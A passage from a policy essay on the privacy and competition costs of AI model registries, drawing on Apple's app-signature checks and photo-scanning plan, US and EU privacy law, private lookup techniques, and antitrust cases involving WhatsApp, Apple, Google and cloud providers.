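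Government access is another privacy risk. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) argue in *Bugs in our Pockets* that democracies restrain government searches partly by keeping them expensive. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, while searching a database that a company already keeps costs almost nothing.

People may also change their behaviour because they expect to be watched. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, which were legal to read, fell by at least a fifth after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic American intelligence agencies were collecting. A researcher who studies models without safeguards might similarly avoid downloading one if the download were recorded.

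Finally, somebody may find a new use for the records, which would require only a change in the law or in company policy, not a breach. Copyright owners might want to know who runs a model trained on pirated books, and an employer might want to know what its staff run at home.

### What Macs were sending to Apple

Apple's certificate server slowed down on 12 November 2020, which led people to examine what their Macs were sending it. Macs skipped the revocation check when they were offline, but that day they still ran it because the server was reachable.

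Paul (2020) claimed in *Your Computer Isn't Yours* that macOS sent Apple a hash of every program a person ran, along with the time and the computer's internet address. According to Paul, Apple could use this data to tell which app someone had opened and roughly where they were.

Two days later, *Does Apple really log every app you run?* (2020) corrected part of this. It captured the request that a Mac sent when Firefox opened, and decoded its 80 bytes. They contained the serial number of the developer's certificate, not a hash of the app. Mozilla used the same certificate for Firefox and its email program, Thunderbird, so the request did not show which of them had opened. Closing and reopening Firefox did not trigger a second request.

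The certificate could still reveal which app someone was using. EFF pointed out that Adobe signs many apps, while the Tor Project signs almost nothing for ordinary users except Tor Browser, which people use to hide their browsing. The requests were also unencrypted, so a user's internet provider or a hacker on the same café Wi-Fi could read them.

Apple replied within days that it had never combined this data with information about users or their devices. It stopped logging internet addresses and promised that within a year it would encrypt the checks, protect them better against server failures and add a setting to turn them off. It also began to reuse each result for 12 hours instead of five minutes, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple should help Ukraine by fulfilling its promises* (2022). By March 2022, tests showed that the requests were encrypted, but users still could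 not opt out.

*Apple Memory Holes OCSP Preference* (2023) records that Apple had removed all three promises from its support page by late September 2023. Apple's *Safely open apps on your Mac* still says the company does not log the addresses, but it does not mention an opt-out. Encryption keeps strangers from reading the requests, but Apple still receives them. The developer Jeff Johnson complained that nobody outside Apple can verify what it logs.

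A model registry could reveal more than Apple's check did. If a computer sent the registry the hash of a model file, the hash would identify that exact model, so Paul's description would be accurate for such a registry even though it was wrong about Macs.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would look for known images of child sexual abuse among photos on their way to iCloud, its online storage service. Searching files on the user's own device is called *client-side scanning*. Apple's version would have worked as follows:

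1. Child-protection organisations supply hashes of known images. Apple uses a hash only if organisations in two jurisdictions have supplied it.
2. The phone compares each photo with the list. It uses a *perceptual hash*, which usually stays the same when someone resizes or slightly alters an image.
3. Encryption hides any matches from the phone's owner, and from Apple until there are at least 30.
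4. Apple then sees low-resolution copies of the matching photos, checks them with a second, secret hash and has an employee review them.
5. Apple reports confirmed images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse.

Critics of Apple's plan to scan iPhones for child sex abuse images asked whether governments could force the company to search for other material. Apple answered that it "will refuse any such demands", according to Daring Fireball's *Apple Publishes FAQ for Their New Child Safety Features (PDF)* (2021). On 3 September 2021, Apple delayed the plan, citing feedback from customers, advocacy groups and researchers (PBS's *Apple delays plan to scan iPhones for child sex abuse images* (2021)).

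Six weeks after Apple announced the delay, a paper by Abelson and thirteen other security experts argued that a company scanning its own servers examines what users have chosen to share, while client-side scanning examines what they have kept to themselves. Apple could also weaken its safeguards by lowering the threshold of 30 or dropping the two-jurisdiction rule, and a government could press it to do so. Apple had already moved Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres under a state-owned company's control. In September 2021 it removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

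The experts also doubted that anyone could hold the system to account. The public can't inspect a list of abuse images, because possessing the images is a crime. Within 48 hours of the publication of Apple's hashing code, people had made images whose hashes matched those of unrelated images. Someone could use such images to overwhelm Apple's reviewers or throw suspicion on an innocent person.

Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan* (Pitz) reprints an August 2023 letter in which Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, explained why. He wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new ways to get in, and that scanning systems on other platforms had already caught innocent parents. He also asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political or religious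 material, which was much the same objection Apple had dismissed two years earlier.

In February 2026 West Virginia sued Apple, alleging that it let people store and share abuse images on iCloud. The Record reports that the complaint cites Apple's decision to abandon the planned check.

The EU is still debating how far such scanning should go. Negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, from a planned law against child sexual abuse. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that interim rules let companies scan other content voluntarily until April 2028. As of late November, negotiators had not settled whether scanning should require a judge's approval.

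A check for registered models would avoid some of these problems. The list could be public, because it would contain only hashes of lawful models. Ordinary hashes practically never match by accident, and the computer could refuse a file without reporting it to anyone. But once an operating system searches people's files for one thing, an update can make it search for another. Using a secret block-list to detect altered copies of banned models would also bring back most of the experts' other objections.

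### Objections to identifying cloud customers

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to identify foreign cloud customers would have created especially detailed files. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, providers would have collected payment details and the internet addresses from which customers used or administered their accounts, with the date and time of each access. They would have kept their records for two years. An internet address usually shows roughly where someone is, so the file could also have shown roughly where an account holder had traveled.

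The news site TorrentFreak warned that the proposal would end anonymous cloud accounts. It exempted customers only if they and all their beneficial owners were American, but providers can't know that without checking, so Americans would have been affected too. An American running a support forum for abuse victims under a pseudonym would have had to give the hosting company their real name.

The department said many providers already collected the required information. Gilbert + Tobin said this might be "a pious hope", given how much the proposal demanded. Providers could have sought an exemption by running an approved programme to detect abuse, which would have closely examined only suspicious accounts. This would have required fewer identity documents but more monitoring of customers' activity.

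Heim and colleagues avoid much of this problem by focusing on customers whose computing jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. These customers are companies, few of which expect to be anonymous. This focus means their scheme would miss an attacker with ten chips.

### American law on access to records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before a search. But under the *third-party doctrine*, people lose this protection for information they have given to a company. In 1976 the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records, even though federal law had required the bank to keep them. A cloud provider's records of its customers' identities look much like those bank records.

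The Court has since limited the doctrine. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), it held that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of location data from a phone company. On 29 June 2026, in Chatrie v. United States, it ruled 6–3 that the same applies to two hours of location data held by Google. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

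A list of the models someone opens at home arguably deserves the same protection, because the computer would create it automatically and it could reveal intimate facts. But both cases were about location, and ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) notes that Chatrie left other important questions to lower courts.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 adds rules for companies that store or process data for the public. In practice, police need a warrant to read a customer's files. They need a court order for most other records about the customer, which requires specific facts showing the records are relevant to an investigation. A subpoena, which investigators can often issue without a judge, is enough to get the customer's name, address, payment details, connection times and internet addresses.

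Much of what the 2024 proposal would have collected falls into this least protected group. The act also lets a provider give private companies records other than the content of files and messages. It may not apply at all to an operating-system maker that receives hashes of models, since Congress wrote it for electronic communications and remote computing services.

### European data protection law

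The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for collecting personal data. It also limits later uses and forbids companies from keeping the data longer than they need it. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A registry law could provide the legal basis, because companies may process data to meet a legal duty, but the law would have to be necessary and proportionate.

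The EU's Court of Justice has enforced that test against lawmakers. In 2014 it struck down a directive that required telephone and internet companies to store records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. In 2022 it struck down a rule that opened registers of company owners to the general public. But in 2024 it allowed a French anti-piracy scheme to use stored internet addresses, as long as safeguards kept them from revealing details of people's private lives.

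The EU's Court of Justice would probably strike down a law requiring a log of every model that Europeans run at home, as it did the Data Retention Directive in 2014. A confidential file on the owners of a few hundred large cloud customers would be much easier to defend.

### Looking up a model privately

A lookup is most private when it happens entirely on the user's computer. If a laptop kept its own copy of the registry, the server's operator would learn that the laptop had updated its copy, but not which models its owner used. A million hashes would take up only 32 megabytes.

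macOS once worked in a similar way. Until 2018 or 2019 it apparently kept a local list of revoked certificates, which Apple at one time updated every couple of weeks, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *macOS has checked app signatures online for over 2 years* (2020). Two weeks is a long time to leave a dangerous model running, so a model registry would need more frequent updates.

Paul suggested that Apple might use a *Bloom filter*, a compressed list that never misses an entry but sometimes reports a match by mistake. For a million hashes and a 1% error rate, it needs only about 1.2 megabytes. On an allow-list, an error would let an unregistered model through, so the full list is worth the extra space. On a block-list, an error would stop a lawful model, but the computer could then check the match online.

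Local copies work only if the authority will publish the list. If it won't, or if the computer has little storage, the computer can send just the beginning of a hash. If it sends the first 12 bits, there are 2^12, or 4,096, possible beginnings, so a million registered hashes divide into groups of about 244. The server returns the whole group and the computer looks for an exact match. The server's operator learns only that the file, if registered, is one of about 244. Have I Been Pwned, a site that tells people whether their passwords have leaked, uses the same method with 20 bits.

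| Bits sent | Registered hashes in the group | Size of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 3,900 | 125 kilobytes |
| 12 | about 244 | 8 kilobytes |
| 20 | about 1 | 32 bytes |

Sending only the first 20 bits of a password's hash keeps the password private because the site stores hundreds of millions of passwords, and many of them share the same 20 bits. In a registry with only a million entries, 20 bits would usually identify the model.

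Even a group of 244 models may offer less privacy than its size suggests. If one model has a million users and the other 243 have a thousand each, the server's operator can guess the popular one and be right about 80% of the time. Large models also come in several files, and if a computer looked up two of them separately, the operator could combine the results. On average, only 0.06 other models would match both by chance. The registry should therefore use a single hash for the whole model.

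The server would still receive the computer's internet address. An independent relay could hide the address by forwarding encrypted requests. The relay would receive the address but couldn't read the request, and the registry would receive only the 12 bits. This works as long as the relay and the registry don't share their records.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A cloud customer could use one to prove that its model is registered without naming the model. The registry would arrange its million hashes in a tree and publish the value at the top. About 20 other hashes link any entry to that value, and the customer would prove that it knows a valid set of links without showing them.

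But anyone can read a public registry, so knowing a registered hash proves very little. The proof has to be tied to the model that the customer's machines are running. Remote attestation could do this if the provider trusts the chip. A proof covering every step of the model's calculations would not require trusting the chip, but it would take many times more computing power than running the model.

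Such proofs could also hide a customer's identity. A customer might prove that none of its owners was on a sanctions list without naming them. But if its model later caused an accident, investigators would have no name to start from. The customer could leave its encrypted name with an independent body that would decrypt it only under a court order, but that body would then become a target for hackers and governments.

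### Keeping records for less time

Cloud providers can reduce privacy costs by deleting records sooner, because nobody can steal or demand a deleted record. If a provider kept access logs for 30 days instead of two years, a breach would expose about one month of history instead of 24. Apple went further by deciding to stop logging internet addresses. Its users have to trust that it did so, though a regulator could send auditors to check.

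Short retention can also destroy evidence. Megaspeed imported chips for more than two years before Nvidia's audit, and a 30-day log would have held little evidence of who used them at the start. A provider could keep the names of its customers' owners for years but delete daily logs quickly, since the names are more useful to investigators and the logs reveal more about people's habits. If investigators needed one customer's logs for longer, American law already lets them require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a court order.

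## Competition when the enforcer also sells AI

The records that a cloud provider or app store keeps about AI developers would also interest its own AI division. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple run many of the services where a government would place registry checks. All four sell AI products that compete with the ones they would be checking, and three own stakes in other AI developers.

| Company | What it could refuse | Its own AI | Developers it has invested in |
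|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud service | Nova and Ergo models, Alexa | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Microsoft | Cloud service, Windows drivers | Copilot | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Google | Cloud service, Android apps | Gemini | Anthropic |
| Apple | iPhone and Mac apps | Siri, Apple Intelligence | None of similar size |

Some of these ties are large. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Apple agreed in January 2026 to build new versions of Siri on Google's Gemini models, so it also has a reason to want Gemini to do well. If Google's store rejected the study assistant, which competes with Gemini for students' homework questions, outsiders would have trouble telling whether the store had a good reason.

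### When refusing a rival pays

A store that refuses a rival's app gives up the commission on it. Suppose students pay $20 a month each for a rival's study assistant, and the store keeps 30%, or $6. The store's owner also sells its own assistant, which earns a profit of $15 a month per subscriber. Refusing the rival's app is then profitable only if more than 40% of its subscribers switch to the owner's product. If the commission is 15%, the break-even point falls to 20%.

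Regulators and courts have been pushing commissions down. This helps developers, but it also means a store loses less when it turns a developer away. The example leaves out fines and customers who would switch phones to keep an app they like.

Cloud providers usually have more to lose by refusing a competitor. A laboratory that rents 40,000 H100s at $2 an hour each pays about $700 million a year. But when chips are scarce, the provider loses very little by refusing, because it can rent the same chips to another customer or give them to its own researchers.

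### Delay, vagueness and rivals' data

A platform can hurt a competitor without banning it, by delaying its approval. In May 2025 Epic Games submitted its game Fortnite to Apple's American app store, which had not carried it for almost five years. Apple said it would not act on the submission until an appeals court had ruled on a related request. A judge told Apple to resolve the matter or send the responsible official to her courtroom, and Fortnite was back in the store 11 days after Epic submitted it. Fortnite could survive that wait, but a two-month safety review could use up most of an AI developer's lead over its competitors.

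Vague refusals are harder to contest. If a store tells the study company that its assistant "does not meet our AI safety standards", the company doesn't know what to fix, and a court has little to examine.

The checks would also give platforms information about their competitors. A registry filing might describe a model's training data, failed safety tests and planned release date. Even without a filing, a cloud provider's AI division could estimate when a competitor's next model will be ready from the same usage records that reveal a large training run to a regulator. Amazon faced a similar complaint about its shopping site, and in December 2022 it promised the European Commission not to use independent sellers' private data to compete with them.

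### WhatsApp's ban on rival chatbots

Businesses connect their systems to Meta's messaging service WhatsApp through an interface called the Business API. AI companies used it to offer chatbots inside WhatsApp, free of charge, until Meta changed the terms on 15 October 2025. The new terms excluded companies whose main offering was AI but allowed those, such as travel agents, that used AI incidentally. The terms, as quoted by Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, let Meta decide "in its sole discretion" which companies to exclude, so the study company could not have known whether its assistant would be allowed.

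The Italian authority was already investigating the prominence WhatsApp gave to Meta's assistant, Meta AI. On 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy because they might irreparably harm competition before the case ended, as AGCM's *A576* (2025) explains. Meta called the decision "fundamentally flawed" and said chatbots had strained systems it had not designed for them, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025).

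Elsewhere in Europe the ban took full effect on 15 January 2026. In March, during a European Commission investigation, Meta let rivals back in for a fee, which the Commission considered so high that it amounted to the same ban. On 9 June the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge, said in her *Press remarks* (2026) that the order lasts until the investigation ends or, at the latest, until June 2029.

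The Commission also rejected Meta's argument about technical strain, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. That decision is the closest precedent for a platform that cites the safety or stability of its service to exclude competing AI. The findings are provisional, though, and Meta appealed in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May.

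Meta still applies its policy where no authority has stopped it. On 4 December 2026 it gave Twin, a French company with an assistant on WhatsApp, 30 days to stop sending ordinary replies to users outside the European Economic Area, Türkiye and Brazil (Faisal 2026, *Meta Gives French AI Assistant Twin 30 Days to Leave WhatsApp*). Five days later Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, opened its own investigation and said it was prepared to intervene before reaching a final decision, according to The News International's *Meta faces UK probe over access for rival AI agents on WhatsApp* (2026).

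The law gives less help to developers that a platform has never admitted. According to the law firm Steptoe in *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, an EU authority can challenge the withdrawal of access more easily than a first refusal, which is generally illegal only if rivals cannot do without the service. An app store that expelled the study assistant would therefore run a greater legal risk than one that never let it in.

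The WhatsApp order also came unusually fast. EU competition investigations last almost four years on average, according to a study cited in Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures*. The Commission opened its case on Google's shopping service in 2010, decided it in 2017 and won the last appeal in 2024, which is longer than most start-ups could wait.

### Epic against Apple and Google

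Epic sued Apple and Google in August 2020 after they removed Fortnite for bypassing their payment systems. Apple won most of its case. The judge accepted in 2021 that Apple had legitimate security reasons for controlling how people install iPhone apps, and an appeals court agreed in 2023.

Apple lost on one point, and the judge ordered it to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple responded in 2024 by charging up to 27% on purchases made through links to outside payment options and showing a full-screen warning to anyone who tapped one. In April 2025 the judge found Apple in contempt, citing internal messages in which employees had favoured wording because it sounded scary. The appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but said Apple could seek some commission.

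An app store that also sells AI can protect its own sales by wording a true warning about risk in an alarming way. A regulator that asks platforms to warn people about unregistered AI should therefore write the warning itself.

Google lost its case before a jury in December 2023. One difference was that Apple had always kept other stores off the iPhone, while Google had opened Android to them and then made deals with phone makers and developers that discouraged their use. In October 2024 a judge ordered Google to carry rival app stores inside its Play Store for three years. Google may screen them for safety, but only as far as necessary, and disputes go first to a committee of three technical experts. Epic and Google each choose one, and those two choose the third. An appeals court upheld the order in July 2025.

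In November 2025 Epic and Google proposed a settlement that would make it easier for people to install "registered" app stores that met certain safety standards. Google would then keep two lists, one of registered app stores and one of Android developers whose identity it has checked, that determine how easily competitors can reach Android users.

### Apple's security case against the Digital Markets Act

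The EU does not wait for someone like Epic to win a lawsuit. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties in advance on *gatekeepers*, the large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. Several of these duties would affect an AI registry:

- Apple and Google must allow other app stores on their phones.
- They must give competitors free access to the phone features that their own products use.
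- They must admit apps to their stores on fair and non-discriminatory terms.
- They may not use business customers' private data to compete with them.

The first two duties have security exceptions. A gatekeeper can protect its devices if it shows that its measures are "strictly necessary and proportionate".

Apple relies on the exception to scan all iPhone apps in the EU, including those from rival stores, for malware and fraud. The scan does not assess an app's subject matter. In February 2025 a rival store began distributing a pornography app, and Apple complained that the DMA had forced it to allow this. Checking AI registration numbers during the scan would be convenient, since the scan covers every store, but it would also give Apple a say over everything its competitors' stores offer.

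An AI assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps needs much the same access as spyware. In December 2024 Apple said that Meta had made 15 requests for access to iPhone technology, and that some of them could expose users' messages and photos. Meta replied that Apple was using privacy as an excuse. In March 2025 the European Commission ordered Apple to open several features to other companies' devices and to follow a fixed procedure for handling requests. Apple challenged the order in court.

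Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform* reports that Apple blamed the DMA in June 2026 for delaying its new Siri in Europe, and that the Commission rejected the accusation. Apple is right that the access it would give its own assistant is dangerous in the wrong hands, but that danger justifies checking each developer, not excluding all of them.

### Inquiries into Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

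An AI developer that objects to a cloud provider's decision can switch providers only if switching is practical. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry found that competition in British cloud services was not working well, partly because customers faced technical and commercial obstacles to switching. It also found that Microsoft's software licences put Amazon and Google at a disadvantage. The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which Apple and Google already have for their mobile platforms.

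On 8 December 2026 the European Commission made Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure the first cloud services subject to the Digital Markets Act. They have six months to comply. Cloud services had fallen below the act's numerical thresholds, which count users, because providers mostly sell to businesses (Kirkwood 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). The Commission designated the two anyway because so many companies depend on them. Amazon said it would go to court, and Microsoft objected that the Commission had left out Google (Faisal 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*).

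Customers should now find it easier to move their data and to switch between software services on the two clouds. But Kirkwood notes that lawmakers designed few of the act's duties for the cloud, and the Commission is still investigating whether the act suits the industry. The duty to offer fair and non-discriminatory access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not clouds. An AI laboratory that Azure refused to serve would have to rely on ordinary competition law, under which investigations take longer.

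Easier switching between providers makes AI rules harder to enforce. It helps a developer that wants to move an unregistered training run before anyone investigates as much as it helps one that a provider has refused unfairly.

### A $2 million bill

A compliance cost that is the same for everyone weighs most on small companies. Suppose the tests, lawyers and forms needed to register an AI system cost $2 million a year:

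| Annual revenue | Share taken by the bill |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% |
| $200 million | 1% |
| $2 billion | 0.1% |
| $100 billion | 0.002% |

If the smallest company keeps 15% of its revenue as profit, it earns $3 million, and the $2 million bill takes two-thirds of that. The bill would have little effect on the largest company, which might even welcome the rule, since keeping ten start-ups out of the market could be worth far more to it than $2 million.

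Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, offers some evidence of this effect. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that it had led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave, and that the number of new apps had fallen by half. Some of the apps that left may have been worth losing because they misused data. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can know which of the apps that were never released would have been good.

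### Why governments would still choose large platforms

Large platforms already do this kind of work on a scale that no new authority could soon match. Apple reviewed about 7.7 million app submissions in 2024 and rejected 1.9 million. It could add a registry lookup to each review with little extra effort. Big companies see attacks and fraud across hundreds of millions of devices, so they may notice a dangerous app before a regulator does. They can also afford to fight an unlawful government order, which a small app store probably cannot.

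Reach matters even more, because an official can have a dangerous app withdrawn from most phones in an afternoon when there are only two main stores. If there were 50, all 50 companies would have to act, and the app would stay available until the slowest one removed it.

An independent body could not replace the platforms as enforcers, because only Apple can stop iPhones from running an app and only Amazon can switch off Amazon's machines. But someone else can decide which AI systems the platforms must refuse, so relying on platforms to carry out the rules is no reason to let them write the rules too.

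### Do the remedies work?

A **public registry** removes most of the platform's discretion. If the study assistant's number is valid and belongs to the company that submitted the app, the store has no safety reason under the registry law to refuse the app. The store could still cite its other rules, so the authority would need to see those refusals too. The public list should show only the name, number and status of each system. The authority can keep test results and release plans where competitors can't read them.

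Equal treatment is hard to apply to a platform's own products. Siri comes with every iPhone and does not go through store review. If Meta had charged Meta AI the same fee as its rivals, the money would only have moved from one part of Meta to another. The authority itself would therefore have to check the platform's own AI, and judge fees by whether an independent company could afford them.

Figures can show unequal treatment that no single case would prove. If a store rejects 20 of 500 AI apps that don't compete with its own, and 60 of 500 that do, it should have to explain the difference, though the reason may be that the competing apps are riskier. In February 2026 Apple and Google offered the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) commitments to review apps fairly and not to misuse the data they collect during review. The CMA planned to track figures such as review times and rejections.

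A deadline needs a rule for what happens when a store misses it. Automatic refusal would reward the store for doing nothing, while automatic approval could let a dangerous app through during a busy week. A registry allows a compromise, in which a late decision counts as approval only if the app has a valid registry number.

Stores should also give **reasons for refusal**, naming the rule and the evidence, as the EU already requires when a store removes an app. Such a requirement would have made Meta's "sole discretion" hard to defend. Stores will sometimes be right to withhold details that would help fraudsters, but they can show those details to the authority in confidence.

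**Independent certifiers** could take the safety judgement away from competitors. Their independence depends on who pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. An AI authority could assign and pay certifiers in the same way, if there were enough qualified people who didn't already work for the large developers.

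Exempting small firms spares them the cost of registration, but a company with ten employees can release a model that helps people attack computer networks. Sharing the cost in proportion to revenue would make registration affordable for small firms without exempting them. Suppose 99 companies each earn $20 million, one earns $100 billion, and registering all 100 costs $200 million. Each small company would pay about $39,000 instead of $2 million, and the large one would pay about $196 million. The large company would complain that it was paying for its rivals' tests. Lawmakers could respond by capping its share or by exempting low-risk uses, such as a recipe assistant, regardless of who offers them.

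### When one law says admit and another says refuse

A registry duty and a duty to open a platform can conflict. The June order requires Meta to readmit AI assistants to WhatsApp on the terms that applied before October 2025, when registration was not a condition. If an EU country then told messaging services to refuse unregistered assistants, the two orders, read literally, would require Meta both to admit and to refuse the same unregistered chatbot. EU law takes precedence over national law, so the national rule would probably have to give way unless the Commission changed its order.

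An EU-wide registry would be easier to reconcile with the DMA, because the same lawmakers could state which duty comes first. The DMA's exceptions for protecting devices would not be enough. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice doesn't damage the phone, so Apple could not easily argue that excluding it is necessary to protect the phone's integrity. The act also lets the Commission exempt a gatekeeper from a particular duty on grounds of public health or public security. That exemption might cover excluding a model that helps people make biological weapons, but it is unlikely to cover excluding a study assistant because of a missing form.

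In the United States, the order against Google gives the company more freedom, since it allows Google to screen the rival stores it carries. The order would probably permit a registration check if Google applied the same check to its own store.

A platform's defence in a competition case also depends on how precisely the government words the duty. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997 that competition law does not apply to conduct that national law requires, if the law leaves the company no room to act differently. Apple might have that defence if a law ordered stores to refuse every AI app without a valid number, but it would not if the law told them to take "reasonable steps against unsafe AI", because Apple would then be choosing which of its competitors to refuse.
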